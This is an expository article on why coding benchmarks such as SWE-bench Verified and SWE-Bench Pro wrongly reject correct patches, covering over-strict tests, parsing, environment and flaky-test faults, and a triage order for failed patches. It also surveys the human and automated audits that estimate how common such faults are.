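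Some cases remain arguable. Cookiecutter creates a project folder from a template and can run small scripts called hooks as it does so. A user complained that when a hook failed, the program deleted files that were already in the folder. Two of the three evaluation tests check that the files also survive a different failure, in which the template refers to an undefined variable, so a patch that deals only with hooks passes one test. A reviewer could argue that a careful developer would protect a user's files from any failure, or that the user reported only a problem with hooks. Liu and colleagues judged the extra requirement legitimate but the description inadequate, which seems right to me only if losing files is the real complaint.

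### Faults in reading the log

A patch can also fail because the grading program misreads the results. SWE-bench uses a parser to extract each test's name and result from the log. Yu and colleagues found that it mishandled results that ran over more than one line. In django-13710, Django printed a test's name on one line and "Regression for #9362 ... ok" on the next, and the parser recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name. When they repaired the parser, the lists of required tests changed for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of simpler bug fixes.

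The repaired parser changed the grades of 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified, all from pass to fail. Yu and colleagues had collected only patches that originally passed, so they could find only false acceptances. The number of correct patches that the old parser rejected is unknown.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) provides further evidence that parsing faults can cause false rejections. The paper's own grading program failed the reference patches for 23 of the 50 SWE-bench tasks it was tried on. In three tasks, codes for coloured text had caused parsing errors. In another seven, the test names no longer matched SWE-bench's records. The testing tool pytest can run one test function on many inputs, and it generates a name for each run. If those names change, a required test can pass under its new name while the grader marks the old name as missing, which counts as a failure.

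The 46% failure rate is for one home-made program before its creators repaired it, and the official program should do much better. Even so, Liu and colleagues had to drop three tasks from SWE-bench Verified because the recorded test names did not match those in the log. The sign of this fault is a report that lists tests as failed or missing when the log shows they passed.

*SWE-Factory* avoids parsing by using the exit code, a number that a program returns on finishing to signal success or failure. This works well for checking that a whole set of tests fails before the reference patch and passes after it. It is less useful for grading, because a single number doesn't show whether a required test or an unrelated one failed.

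### Faults in the environment

A test's result can depend on the operating system, the version of Python and the installed libraries. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) identified 28 tests that failed when researchers kept the code under test the same but changed the operating system, the browser or the version of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser.

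A missing module is a typical sign of a faulty test environment, but it can be misread. *SWE-Next* (2026) describes a patch for pex, a tool that packages Python programs, whose last failing test reported `No module named 'contextvars'`. The researchers classed this as a fault in the environment. However, the bug report said that pex broke imports from Python's standard library, which includes `contextvars` in recent versions, so a patch that didn't work might produce the same error. Running the reference patch in the same environment would show whether the environment was at fault.

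Tests that need network access can also reject a correct fix. Many graders now cut off the internet so that AI systems can't look up the original fix. Liu and colleagues found nine tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests need the internet, for example to send files to a public test site or check that web links work. With the network off, these tests time out whatever the patch contains. Liu and colleagues excluded all nine tasks but kept another that timed out with or without the network, reasoning that a slow test is part of the task. A timeout is ambiguous until someone has timed the reference patch, because a patch that gets stuck in a loop also times out and deserves to fail.

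The environment can also favour the reference patch, as a narrow test does. Some offline graders come with a store of the libraries that the reference patch needs. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) built such stores for 11 Go tasks whose reference patches changed the project's libraries. All 11 reference patches passed. Of 15 other patches that the original grader had accepted, six failed every time, but all six passed once the store included the libraries they used. In one task, patches from three models each used a version of the semver library that the reference patch didn't use. Ding and colleagues picked these tasks because they expected trouble, so six out of 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

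### Flaky tests

A flaky test, which gives different results on different runs of the same code, can fail a good patch, but this seems to be rare on SWE-bench Verified. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 archived evaluations of patches from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code. They ran each one three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Only two evaluations gave mixed results with four processors, and only those two had a different majority result with a quarter of a processor. Both involved the same task, sphinx-10466. None of the 11,574 runs timed out. However, the sample came from only three software projects.

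Lasting differences were more common. In 23 cases the archived grade disagreed with all six new runs:

- Seven came from a task in Astropy whose list of required tests had changed since the first grading.
- Nine came from two Sphinx tasks whose tests fetch a web page, which the new runs could not reach.
- Seven came from one Django task. These patches had failed originally and now passed every time, but on a second machine the original result came back. Ding and colleagues could not find the cause.

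Rebuilding the software environments from newer versions changed 16 majority results. So repeating a test several times on one machine, the usual check for flakiness, would have missed most of the unreliable grades in this sample.

The reference patch can itself cause random test failures. The one for sympy-13852 fixed the reported bug but made some tests fail at random, and the SymPy developers later had to correct it. SWE-bench still uses the original version.

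### A triage order for a failed patch

The cheapest checks should come first, since there's no point in debating a test's fairness if the reference patch can't pass it either.

1. **Rerun the reference patch.** Use the same machine, environment and time limit as for the failed patch, and run it at least three times. In one Go task that Ding and colleagues tested, the reference patch crashed in one run out of three. If it fails, the grade says nothing about the other patch until someone repairs the environment. If it passes, the environment may still lack a library that only the other patch needs, so look for failed downloads and missing modules in that patch's log.

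2. **Rerun the failed patch on the original tests.** If it now passes, the first result came from a flaky test or a difference between environments, and both logs are worth keeping. If it fails in the same way, compare the names of the failed tests with the raw log to rule out a parsing fault.

3. **Read the failing assertion.** Start with the first error, because one failed import can bring down a whole file. Write down the input, the result that the test expected and the result that the patch gave. Check also whether any regression tests failed. On tasks that Aggarwal and Hu judged over-strict, 90% of the failing patches failed only evaluation tests, compared with 51% on tasks that looked fair. A broken regression test suggests that the patch did some damage of its own.

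4. **Trace the expected result to the task description.** Look for a sentence that states it. If there isn't one, look for a pattern in the existing code that leaves only one reasonable choice. If there isn't one of those either, try to describe a sensible fix that would fail the same assertion. Being able to do so means that the test is over-strict. Then read the merged change and the comments under the bug report, which will often explain where the extra demand came from.

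A patch that fails an over-strict assertion may still be wrong. Python stops a test function at the first assertion that fails, so later checks in that function don't run. A patch that words its error message differently might also raise that error at the wrong time, and the log would look the same either way. To find out, the reviewer has to loosen the over-strict assertion and run the test again.

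## How many benchmark tasks reject correct fixes: the human audits

Since 2024, several teams have read the tests of many benchmark tasks to learn how common over-strict tests are. Their published rates range from about 5% of tasks to more than 60%. Much of that spread comes from which tasks each team read and how many reviewers had to object before a task counted as faulty.

### OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench in 2024

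The largest audit produced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random and had three developers review each one. The 93 developers each had to first pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. They were not necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know the code.

They judged whether the description was too vague and whether the evaluation tests would reject valid solutions. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, a project to automate this kind of labelling, set out the scale for the tests:

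- 0: the tests cover all reasonable solutions
- 1: they cover most solutions but may miss unusual ones
- 2: they miss several reasonable solutions
- 3: they are far too narrow or too broad for the reported issue

OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels and counted a 2 or 3 as severe. Under that rule, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject a valid solution, and 38.3% had a vague description. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It took 500 of the roughly 540 that remained for the Verified subset.

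The two complaints overlap heavily. Their rates add up to 99.4%, but only 68.3% of the tasks were removed, so at least 31.1% of the tasks must have received both complaints. That is more than four-fifths of the tasks with vague descriptions. The overlap makes sense because tests often require details that the description leaves out.

GPT-4o's best resolve rate rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the gain didn't come only from removing harder tasks. Many of the excluded tasks were probably close to impossible. But OpenAI described its filter as "likely to be overzealous". It wanted a clean benchmark more than an accurate count of bad tasks, and losing some sound tasks did little harm to that goal.

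### What one objection out of three does to a rate

An invented example shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks have over-strict tests. Each reviewer correctly flags 80% of those tasks and wrongly flags 20% of the other 800, and the reviewers' errors are independent.

| Rule for calling a task faulty | Faulty tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
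| One reviewer's label | 160 | 160 | 32% |
| Any of three reviewers objects | 198 | 390 | 59% |
| At least two of three object | 179 | 83 | 26% |
| All three object | 102 | 6 | 11% |

The true rate is 20% throughout. Suppose one objection is enough to flag a task, and each reviewer independently objects to a share *f* of the sound tasks. Then *k* reviewers wrongly flag 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k* of the sound tasks. If *f* is 20%, three reviewers flag 49% of them and six flag 74%. Adding reviewers therefore makes the count less accurate, although the tasks that remain are more likely to be sound.

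OpenAI's reviewers disagreed a good deal. Oliva and colleagues measured agreement in the published labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the labels about the tests, well below the 0.67 they treat as the minimum for reliable labels. In their own study, seven researchers spent seven weeks labelling 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym, with two people on each task. Their weekly alpha for the tests was never above 0.39, and in one week agreement was slightly worse than chance.

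The alpha of 0.41 gives a rough idea of what lies behind the 61.1%. Let *q* be the share of tasks that the average reviewer flagged, and *m* the share on which the three reviewers split. On a split task, two of the three possible pairs of reviewers disagree, so a random pair disagrees on 2*m*/3 of all tasks. By chance they would disagree on 2*q*(1 − *q*). Then

alpha = 1 − (2*m*/3) / (2*q*(1 − *q*)),

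and all three reviewers objected to the remaining 61.1% − *m*. The answer depends on how many of the splits were two to one against the tests:

| | *q* | *m* | All three objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every split was two to one in favour of the tests | 34% | 40% | 21% |
| Every split was two to one against the tests | 46% | 44% | 17% |

If Oliva and colleagues first reduced OpenAI's labels to "adequate" or "inadequate", as they did with their own, the true figures must lie between these rows. In that case, the average reviewer faulted the tests in 34% to 46% of the tasks, and all three reviewers did so in only about a fifth. These figures include tasks with other defects. Aggarwal and Hu found 112 tasks, or 6.6% of the 1,699, where all three reviewers faulted the tests, rated the description as clear and noted no other major problem.

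### A lower count from SWE-bench Lite

A review from July 2024, a month before OpenAI's, gave a much lower figure. For *Agentless*, a paper on a repair system of the same name, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) classified all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite by hand, using the task description and the reference patch. They judged that 10.0% of the descriptions lacked necessary information. Some of these omitted a required function name or error message. Others could be read in several ways, only some of which would lead to a fix that passed the tests. Another 5.0% of the descriptions suggested a solution that differed from the developer's and could mislead a solver.

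Xia and colleagues removed both groups, along with the 4.3% of tasks whose descriptions contained the exact patch, which left 249 tasks. The three groups overlap a little, so between 38 and 45 tasks, or 13% to 15% of Lite, had missing or misleading information.

It makes sense that this figure is lower than 61.1%. Lite is an easier selection of tasks, and the researchers recorded one verdict on each instead of keeping the worst of three. They also asked whether the description was adequate, which is slightly different from asking whether the tests are fair. A clear description of one bug can come with tests for two others, as with SymPy's `nthroot_mod`, and a reviewer who concentrates on the description could easily miss that.

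Removing the 51 tasks raised the system's score only slightly, from 32.0% to 33.7%. The system had resolved 12 of them, though some of those 12 may have had the answer in the description.

### Audits of tasks that models fail

After Verified was released, auditors concentrated on the tasks that AI systems still could not solve. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 of the 500 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had resolved. They inspected 40 of these for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid.

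If 35% of all the unsolved tasks are invalid, they make up about 6% of the benchmark. If the rate is the same among tasks that only one or two of the five submissions resolved, the total rises to 10%. Brand and Denain put the true figure between 5% and 10%. They say they were deliberately strict to get an upper bound. For example, they counted a task as faulty because its report mentioned a failure with negative hours while the tests also tried negative minutes. Many reviewers would call that test fair, since a careful developer would think of minutes too.

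Forty tasks is a small sample. If the 40 were drawn at random, finding 14 invalid ones is consistent with a true rate of about 22% to 50% among the unsolved tasks. That is 4% to 9% of the whole benchmark, not counting any invalid tasks among those that a submission had resolved.

OpenAI went further in February 2026. It ran its o3 model 64 times on Verified and picked out the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and whenever an engineer raised a problem, another team checked it. The tasks with material flaws, 59.4% of the 138, break down like this:

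| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The recheck matters because six reviewers who each raise a few mistaken objections would together fault a large share of sound tasks. The extra team presumably rejected many of those objections, but OpenAI doesn't report how many, so it is hard to tell how strict the final standard was.

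### Why failed tasks give a high rate

Models are more likely to fail tasks with over-strict tests, so a sample of failures contains a larger share of these tasks than the full benchmark does. Suppose that 100 of 500 tasks have over-strict tests. A model fails 70 of those, and it fails 60 of the other 400 because its code is wrong. Auditors who read only the 130 failures will find over-strict tests in 54% of them, compared with 20% of the full benchmark. If a better model fails the same 70 tasks but only 20 of the other 400, the figure rises to 78%, even though the benchmark hasn't changed.

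Wang, Xu and He read all 500 Verified tasks, looking for mismatches between the bug report and the merged change, and found them in 68 (13.6%). They also checked how many of 131 leaderboard systems had resolved each task. Of the 34 tasks that no system had resolved, 14 (41.2%) were mismatched. Among tasks that more than 100 systems had resolved, the share was 5.7%. An auditor who used the same definition of a fault but read only the unsolved tasks would have reported about three times the rate for the whole benchmark.

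The 59.4% is therefore not a rate for SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues make the same objection, noting that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample. If the labels in OpenAI's audit are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. Counting only tasks with narrow or wide tests, the minimum is 75 (15.0%). If a quarter of the 82 labels were mistaken, the overall minimum would fall to about 12%.

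The true share could be higher because nobody in that audit read the other 362 tasks. o3 solved them consistently, but that doesn't prove their tests are fair, because a model may make the same arbitrary choice as the developer or reproduce the fix from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. An audit of failures misses faulty tasks like these when the model solves them. If just 5% of the 362 are flawed, the total for Verified is 20%.

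### Disagreement over the same 500 tasks

Brand and Denain estimated that at most 10% of Verified was invalid, but OpenAI found that at least 16.4% was. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, since OpenAI chose 138 to read and Brand and Denain extrapolated from 40. But OpenAI also found fault with a larger share of the tasks it read, 59.4% compared with 35%. Its engineers probably objected to more things, or found faults that a smaller team missed, so Brand and Denain's upper bound doesn't limit what another team will find.

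OpenAI and Wang, Xu and He disagree more than their figures of 16.4% and 13.6% suggest. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks in little more than a quarter of the benchmark, while Wang, Xu and He found 68 in the whole benchmark. They must therefore have passed at least 14 tasks that OpenAI rejected, even if all 68 were among OpenAI's 82.

The audits differ even more in the types of fault they found. OpenAI counted 49 tasks with narrow tests, whereas Wang, Xu and He found only one test that required exact text or values missing from the report. Under their strict rule for calling a description incomplete, many unstated details also don't count as faults. They also counted 30 tasks in which the reference patch was incomplete or introduced a new bug, which doesn't always lead to an unfair test. Their 13.6% is best read, then, as a rate of mismatched tasks. The share with over-strict tests could be lower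 or, given how few exact-wording cases they recorded, quite a bit higher.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI used a different procedure for its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which covered the 731 published tasks:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks.
2. AI agents investigated each of these tasks several times. They could run the tests and search the project for conventions that might settle an ambiguity. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, which was that 200 tasks were broken.
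3. Separately, five trained software engineers reviewed each of the 286. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They judged 249 broken.

OpenAI divided both counts by 731, giving 27.4% and 34.1%, and summarized them as about 30%. These are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. They are minimums because no engineer read the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The two reviews rejected 70% and 87% of the suspicious tasks.

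But "broken" includes tests that are too weak, which let incorrect patches pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Subtracting these leaves 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the agent review, so the two nearly agree. The remainders cover over-strict tests, incomplete descriptions and misleading descriptions, all of which can cause a correct patch to fail. The remainders are approximate because the engineers often gave a task several labels, and a task whose main fault was a weak test may also contain an over-strict assertion.

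OpenAI's two reviews agreed more on whether a task was broken than on why. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, but their categories overlapped with the automated review's in only 74% of cases. Anyone repairing these tasks needs to know the category, because a weak test needs more assertions and an over-strict one needs fewer.

Weak tests are even more prominent in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, Jonathan Gabor's independent audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in February 2026. They were the most common problem Gabor found. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Gabor also found that Pro's lists of requirements, which exist to make the tests fair, often include details that no test checks, so a patch can ignore those details and still pass.

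Gabor audited Pro without a panel of human reviewers, using a method similar to that of Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. In that earlier audit, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task's tests from 1 to 5, and Gabor checked the 15 tasks rated 3 or below. Two were fine, and Gabor felt unqualified to judge another three. For the Pro audit, Gabor also looked for overly strict tests and found the Flipt test that requires a faulty operator. The post gives no overall rate for such tests, though a random sample of 100 would have been a good basis for one.

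The figure of 15% to 24% sometimes attributed to this post comes from a commenter, who wrote that they had audited all of SWE-Bench Pro and found that share of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. The range is close to OpenAI's figures when weak tests are excluded, but the commenter doesn't explain who reviewed the tasks or what counted as unsolvable, so the comment adds little support.

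### From faulty tasks to rejected patches

The audits support the following statements about each benchmark:

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Judged faulty | What follows for the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2024 | 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks | 61.1% | All three reviewers faulted the tests in roughly 17% to 21% |
| Xia and colleagues | All 300 in Lite | 38 to 45 | 13% to 15% have missing or misleading information |
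| Brand and Denain | 40 unsolved tasks in Verified | 14 | 5% to 10% invalid, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 in Verified that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | At least 16.4% flawed |
| Wang, Xu and He | All 500 in Verified | 68 | 13.6% mismatched, for various reasons |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 suspicious tasks in Pro | 200 or 249 | At least 27% to 34% broken, including weak tests |

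Probably between 10% and 20% of Verified tasks reject correct fixes. Pro looks worse, at roughly a quarter when weak tests are excluded. Aggarwal and Hu, who used language models as judges, got higher figures of 23% for Verified and 35% for Pro. The human auditors agree that the faults are common, and more so among the tasks that systems fail. They agree much less about which tasks are faulty, so one reviewer's verdict on a single task is less reliable than the totals.

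These shares of tasks are not false-rejection rates, because some correct patches happen to meet the extra demands. Suppose a system wrote a correct patch for every task in Verified, and the grader wrongly rejected patches only on the 82 flawed tasks. It would reject 8 of the 500 patches (1.6%) if nine in ten of the patches for those tasks met the extra demands, and 82 (16.4%) if none did. The audits cannot show how many patches would meet those demands. They also concentrate on tests and descriptions, so they could miss correct patches that fail because of a parsing fault or a missing library.

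To measure the false-rejection rate directly, researchers would choose tasks at random, collect patches for them from several systems, and have reviewers decide which patches are correct without seeing the grades. If the rate is near 10%, they would need about 385 correct patches to estimate it to within three percentage points, and more if many of the patches came from the same few tasks.

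## Finding over-strict tests automatically

Proving that a test is too strict is harder than proving that it is too weak. One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak. When a patch fails, the test may be too strict or the patch may be wrong, and rerunning the test won't show which. Someone first has to judge whether the patch is correct, using a task description written in ordinary prose.

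Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, find weak tests mostly by running code. Their system writes new tests from the task description and keeps those that the reference patch passes but a patch previously graded as successful fails. It found such tests for 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches from five benchmarks (34.4%). A second model discards any new test that requires more than the description does, so the method still needs judgment, but running the reference patch at least confirms that each test checks for a sensible result. Running it doesn't help in the same way with over-strict tests, because the reference patch passes those too, and that doesn't show whether a different patch is also correct.

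Automating the search still makes sense because Oliva and colleagues put the cost of human labelling at about $100,000 per 1,000 tasks.

### A question for two models

Aggarwal and Hu give the judgment to language models. Their prompt asks the model to picture competent developers who work on the project and have read the task description, but have seen neither the tests nor the reference patch. Each of them writes a correct fix. The question is then: "Would every such fix pass the evaluation tests?" The model works towards an answer in five steps:

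1. It states what the description says is wrong or missing.
2. It lists everything the evaluation tests require of a fix, such as names, values, order and messages.
3. It marks each requirement as settled by the description, settled by convention or existing code, or open.
4. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable correct fix that would violate it, or explains why there isn't one.
5. It gives the task a score from 1 to 4.

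In django-16667, for example, the required return value "0-0-0" is open, and a fix that returns the submitted date violates it. The worst assertion determines the score, and a score of 3 or 4 means at least one reasonable fix would fail.

The model gets the description and the tests, but not the repository or the reference patch. This limits it to roughly the information the solver had and stops it from treating the developer's solution as the only correct one. But it also can't look up a project's conventions, which might settle a detail that seems open. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task separately. The lower score counts, so a task is flagged only if both give it a 3 or 4.

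Aggarwal and Hu measured accuracy on tasks already known to be over-strict or fair. The 187 over-strict tasks came from earlier human work. For 112 of them, all three of OpenAI's reviewers had faulted the tests but found nothing else seriously wrong. The other 75 came from SWE-Bench Pro, and a later project had repaired their narrow tests. The 157 fair tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All three reviewers had approved their tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 leaderboard systems had solved them. The successful patches also had to differ from one another, because a test that every system passes with the same patch might still reject other correct fixes.

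They tuned the prompt on 138 of these 344 tasks, froze it, and scored the remaining 206 once:

| | Over-strict, from OpenAI's labels | Over-strict, from SWE-Bench Pro | All over-strict tasks | Fair tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models flag | 65 of 67 | 35 of 45 | 89% | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Claude alone | 65 of 67 | 35 of 45 | 89% | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| GPT alone | 40 of 45 from Pro, 65 of 67 from OpenAI | see left | 94% | 17 of 94 (18%) |

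The first two rows are identical because GPT also flagged every task that Claude flagged among these 206. On the 138 tuning tasks, there was one exception. The agreement rule mainly removes GPT's false flags, and Claude alone would have done about as well on these clear cases. Both models found fewer of the over-strict Pro tasks, probably because Pro's longer descriptions state more names and messages, so more of what a test requires seems to be specified.

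The exact prompt has a modest effect on the results. Running the same prompt a second time on the tuning tasks changed 6 of the 138 flags, and adding the reference patch changed 5. Cutting the instructions to one paragraph lowered the share of over-strict tasks found from 81% to 72%.

### From flags to a rate

On the full benchmarks, both models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). On Verified, neither model flagged 296 tasks, and they split on the other 87. Counting every task that either model flagged would raise the Verified rate to 41%, so automated audits are as sensitive to the voting rule as human ones. The models agreed on 83% of Verified tasks, compared with 91% of the validation tasks, which suggests that a whole benchmark contains many more borderline cases.

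The measured error rates allow a rough correction. If the judges find a share *R* of over-strict tasks and wrongly flag a share *f* of fair ones, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*R* − *f*).

With *R* at 89.3% and *f* at 4.3%, an estimated 22.5% of Verified tasks have over-strict tests, compared with the 23.4% that were flagged, and about 16 of the 117 flags are mistaken. But *f* comes from only 94 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval reaches 10%, which would lower the estimate to 17%. The fair tasks were also easy to clear, so the judges may well make more false flags on ordinary tasks. Pro has no set of known fair tasks, so its 35% estimate assumes that false flags are as rare there as on Verified.

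Leaderboard results are consistent with the flags. On average, the top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. Harder tasks get more flags, but that doesn't explain the gap. Among tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought would take less than 15 minutes, the systems solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest. The gap is about as large for longer tasks. Even so, the judges might be flagging tasks that are difficult for some other reason, and we can't tell from pass rates whether the failed patches were correct.

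### Loosening the tests and regrading the patches

Aggarwal and Hu changed the tests and reran the failed patches against them. They took every patch from the top 30 systems that had failed an evaluation test on a flagged task without breaking a regression test. That gave 2,186 patches for 108 of the 117 tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It received the description, the tests, the reference patch and the judges' objections, but none of the failed patches. It was told to loosen only what the description leaves open, and it could decline if it judged the tests fair. In django-11790, the original test required the integer 255 inside a Python object, and the edited test checks for `maxlength="255"` in the web page instead. Of the 23 patches rerun on that task, 22 passed.

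A revised set of tests had to meet three conditions before Aggarwal and Hu used it:

1. At least one evaluation test still fails on the unfixed code.
2. The reference patch passes every evaluation and regression test.
3. The patches that solved the original task still solve it.

Loosening a test lets more patches pass whether or not the original test was fair. A control experiment measured how much of the effect came from this by repeating the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. In one version, the model had to loosen a requirement even though its prompt said the tests were fine. In another, the model could decline, and it saw no objections from the judges.

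| Tasks | Instructions | Tasks with valid new tests | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | May decline, sees objections | 93 | 1,331 of 2,186 (61%) |
| 108 flagged | May decline, sees no objections | 82 | 49% |
| 79 unflagged | Must loosen something | 76 | 120 of 417 (29%) |
| 79 unflagged | May decline, sees no objections | 0 | 0 of 417 |

The 29% mostly measures false acceptance. Five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 patches, and Aggarwal and Hu read a few from each. For four of the five tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the previously failing patches passed.

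The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than the forced comparison. The model that left those 79 tasks unchanged was also one of the two judges that had cleared them, so the result partly repeats its earlier judgment. The forced comparison avoids this problem but is imprecise, because outcomes for patches to the same task are correlated. The 95% interval for the difference between 61% and 29% runs from 14 to 50 percentage points. Both comparisons also leave out the 87 tasks on which the judges disagreed, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

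### Why the gain is an upper bound

If every newly passing patch counted as a success, each of the top 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. A Trae system using the Doubao Seed Code model would move from third to first, with 439 tasks instead of 394. Forcibly loosening the unflagged tests adds only 2 to 6 tasks per system.

Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound because a patch that passes the looser tests may be wrong in the part those tests no longer check. Their three conditions don't rule this out, since a revised test can reject the unfixed code and accept the known solutions but still accept many wrong patches. The new test for pylint-4661 accepts almost any absolute path that contains the name "pylint". That correctly includes the directory from the bug report, but it would also include `/tmp/pylint`, which the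 report didn't request.

Determining how many patches deserve credit requires reading them, and Aggarwal and Hu read a small sample. If a quarter of all the patches were wrong, and the wrong ones were spread evenly across systems, the median gain would drop from 45 tasks to about 34.

The bound of 60 tasks covers only the patches that passed on regrading, so a system's total number of false rejections could be higher. A correct patch might still fail the revised tests, or belong to one of the 15 tasks that the model declined to change. The judges will also have missed some over-strict tests.

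### What other detectors read

Aggarwal and Hu did not run any rival tool on their validation tasks, and the other tools' creators used different labels, so comparing the tools' accuracy figures doesn't show which tool is most accurate.

| Tool | Evidence it uses | How its creators checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Hu's judges | Description and tests | Earlier human labels, then regraded patches |
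| SPICE | Description, tests, reference patch and repository | OpenAI's labels |
| PAIChecker | Bug report, merged change, the discussion of both and related changes | New labels for 2,738 tasks |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | All the task's files and, optionally, records of AI attempts | Maintainers' repairs and manual review |
| Arctic-SWE's judge | All the task's files, plus new patches that it writes and runs | Training experiments, but no human labels for over-strict tests |

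SPICE, from Oliva and colleagues, imitates OpenAI's 2024 reviewers. One part rates the description, and another rates the tests after a coding assistant has gathered relevant code from the repository. Each part runs three times and takes the majority label. Labelling 1,000 tasks costs $5.10. On 110 tasks, SPICE matched the reviewers' majority label 87.3% of the time for the description but only 68.5% for the tests, according to Aggarwal and Hu. It also uses the reviewers' scale, whose worst score covers both tests that are too narrow and tests that are too broad, so a benchmark's maintainers can't tell from a bad score which way to change the tests.

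*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) independently tested SPICE on tasks where all the human labellers had agreed. Depending on the underlying model, SPICE wrongly flagged 8% to 25% of the adequate Python test suites and 21% to 48% of the adequate suites in seven other languages. Adequate suites far outnumber inadequate ones in the seven-language group, so at the 48% rate roughly three out of four flags would be mistaken.

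The same work shows why access to the repository isn't enough. The description of django-15869 asks Django to deprecate its `length_is` template filter, and the test requires a warning with exact wording. SPICE found the right files and still approved the test. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code found other Django deprecation tests that also check exact wording, and took that as a sign that the wording was intended. But a solver can't work out which words to use just from knowing that Django's tests check them exactly. ExLabel, the tool that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* proposes, did flag the test. It collects lessons from tasks that people have already labelled, and one lesson was that tests shouldn't reject reasonable alternatives.

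Human labellers can miss the same problem. ExLabel found tasks that every labeller had called adequate although the tests required an exact error message missing from the description. It dropped 148 Python tasks from the test-quality data, mainly to remove cases like these. Under the original labels, a detector that correctly flagged such a task would have been marked wrong. The cleaned data may have the opposite flaw, since a detector can now score well by learning to flag tests that require exact messages.

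PAIChecker looks for a different kind of evidence. Wang, Xu and He built it to find mismatches between a bug report and the merged change, and three model-based agents divide the work. One reads the discussion under the report, one compares the scope of the report with that of the change, and one searches GitHub for related changes. Later stages check the agents' labels against the text and the code, and can strike them out. The rule closest to over-strict testing has three parts:

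- The test requires a fixed value, such as a number or a message.
- The reference patch introduces that value as a constant.
- The value does not appear word for word in the bug report.

This is easier to apply consistently than asking what competent developers might do, but it covers less. For example, it excludes a test that imports a new function, as in pylint-4551, because the function name is not a value that the test compares. To check the tool, two people labelled 2,438 tasks from SWE-Gym and 300 from a multilingual version of SWE-bench. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool distinguished mismatched tasks from sound ones with 92% accuracy on SWE-Gym. Its F1 score for unstated values, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are right, was 89.6 out of 100. That score fell to 52.4 with the weaker Qwen 3.5 Plus.

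*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that gives Claude Opus 4.7 a task's files and asks it to find faults in the instructions, the software environment and the grading. Tests that reject valid alternatives are one of several kinds of grading fault. The tool found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks, and in 14.1% of the coding tasks. Without searching the web or looking up the merged changes, it also flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, which OpenAI had singled out in February 2026 as examples of unfair grading.

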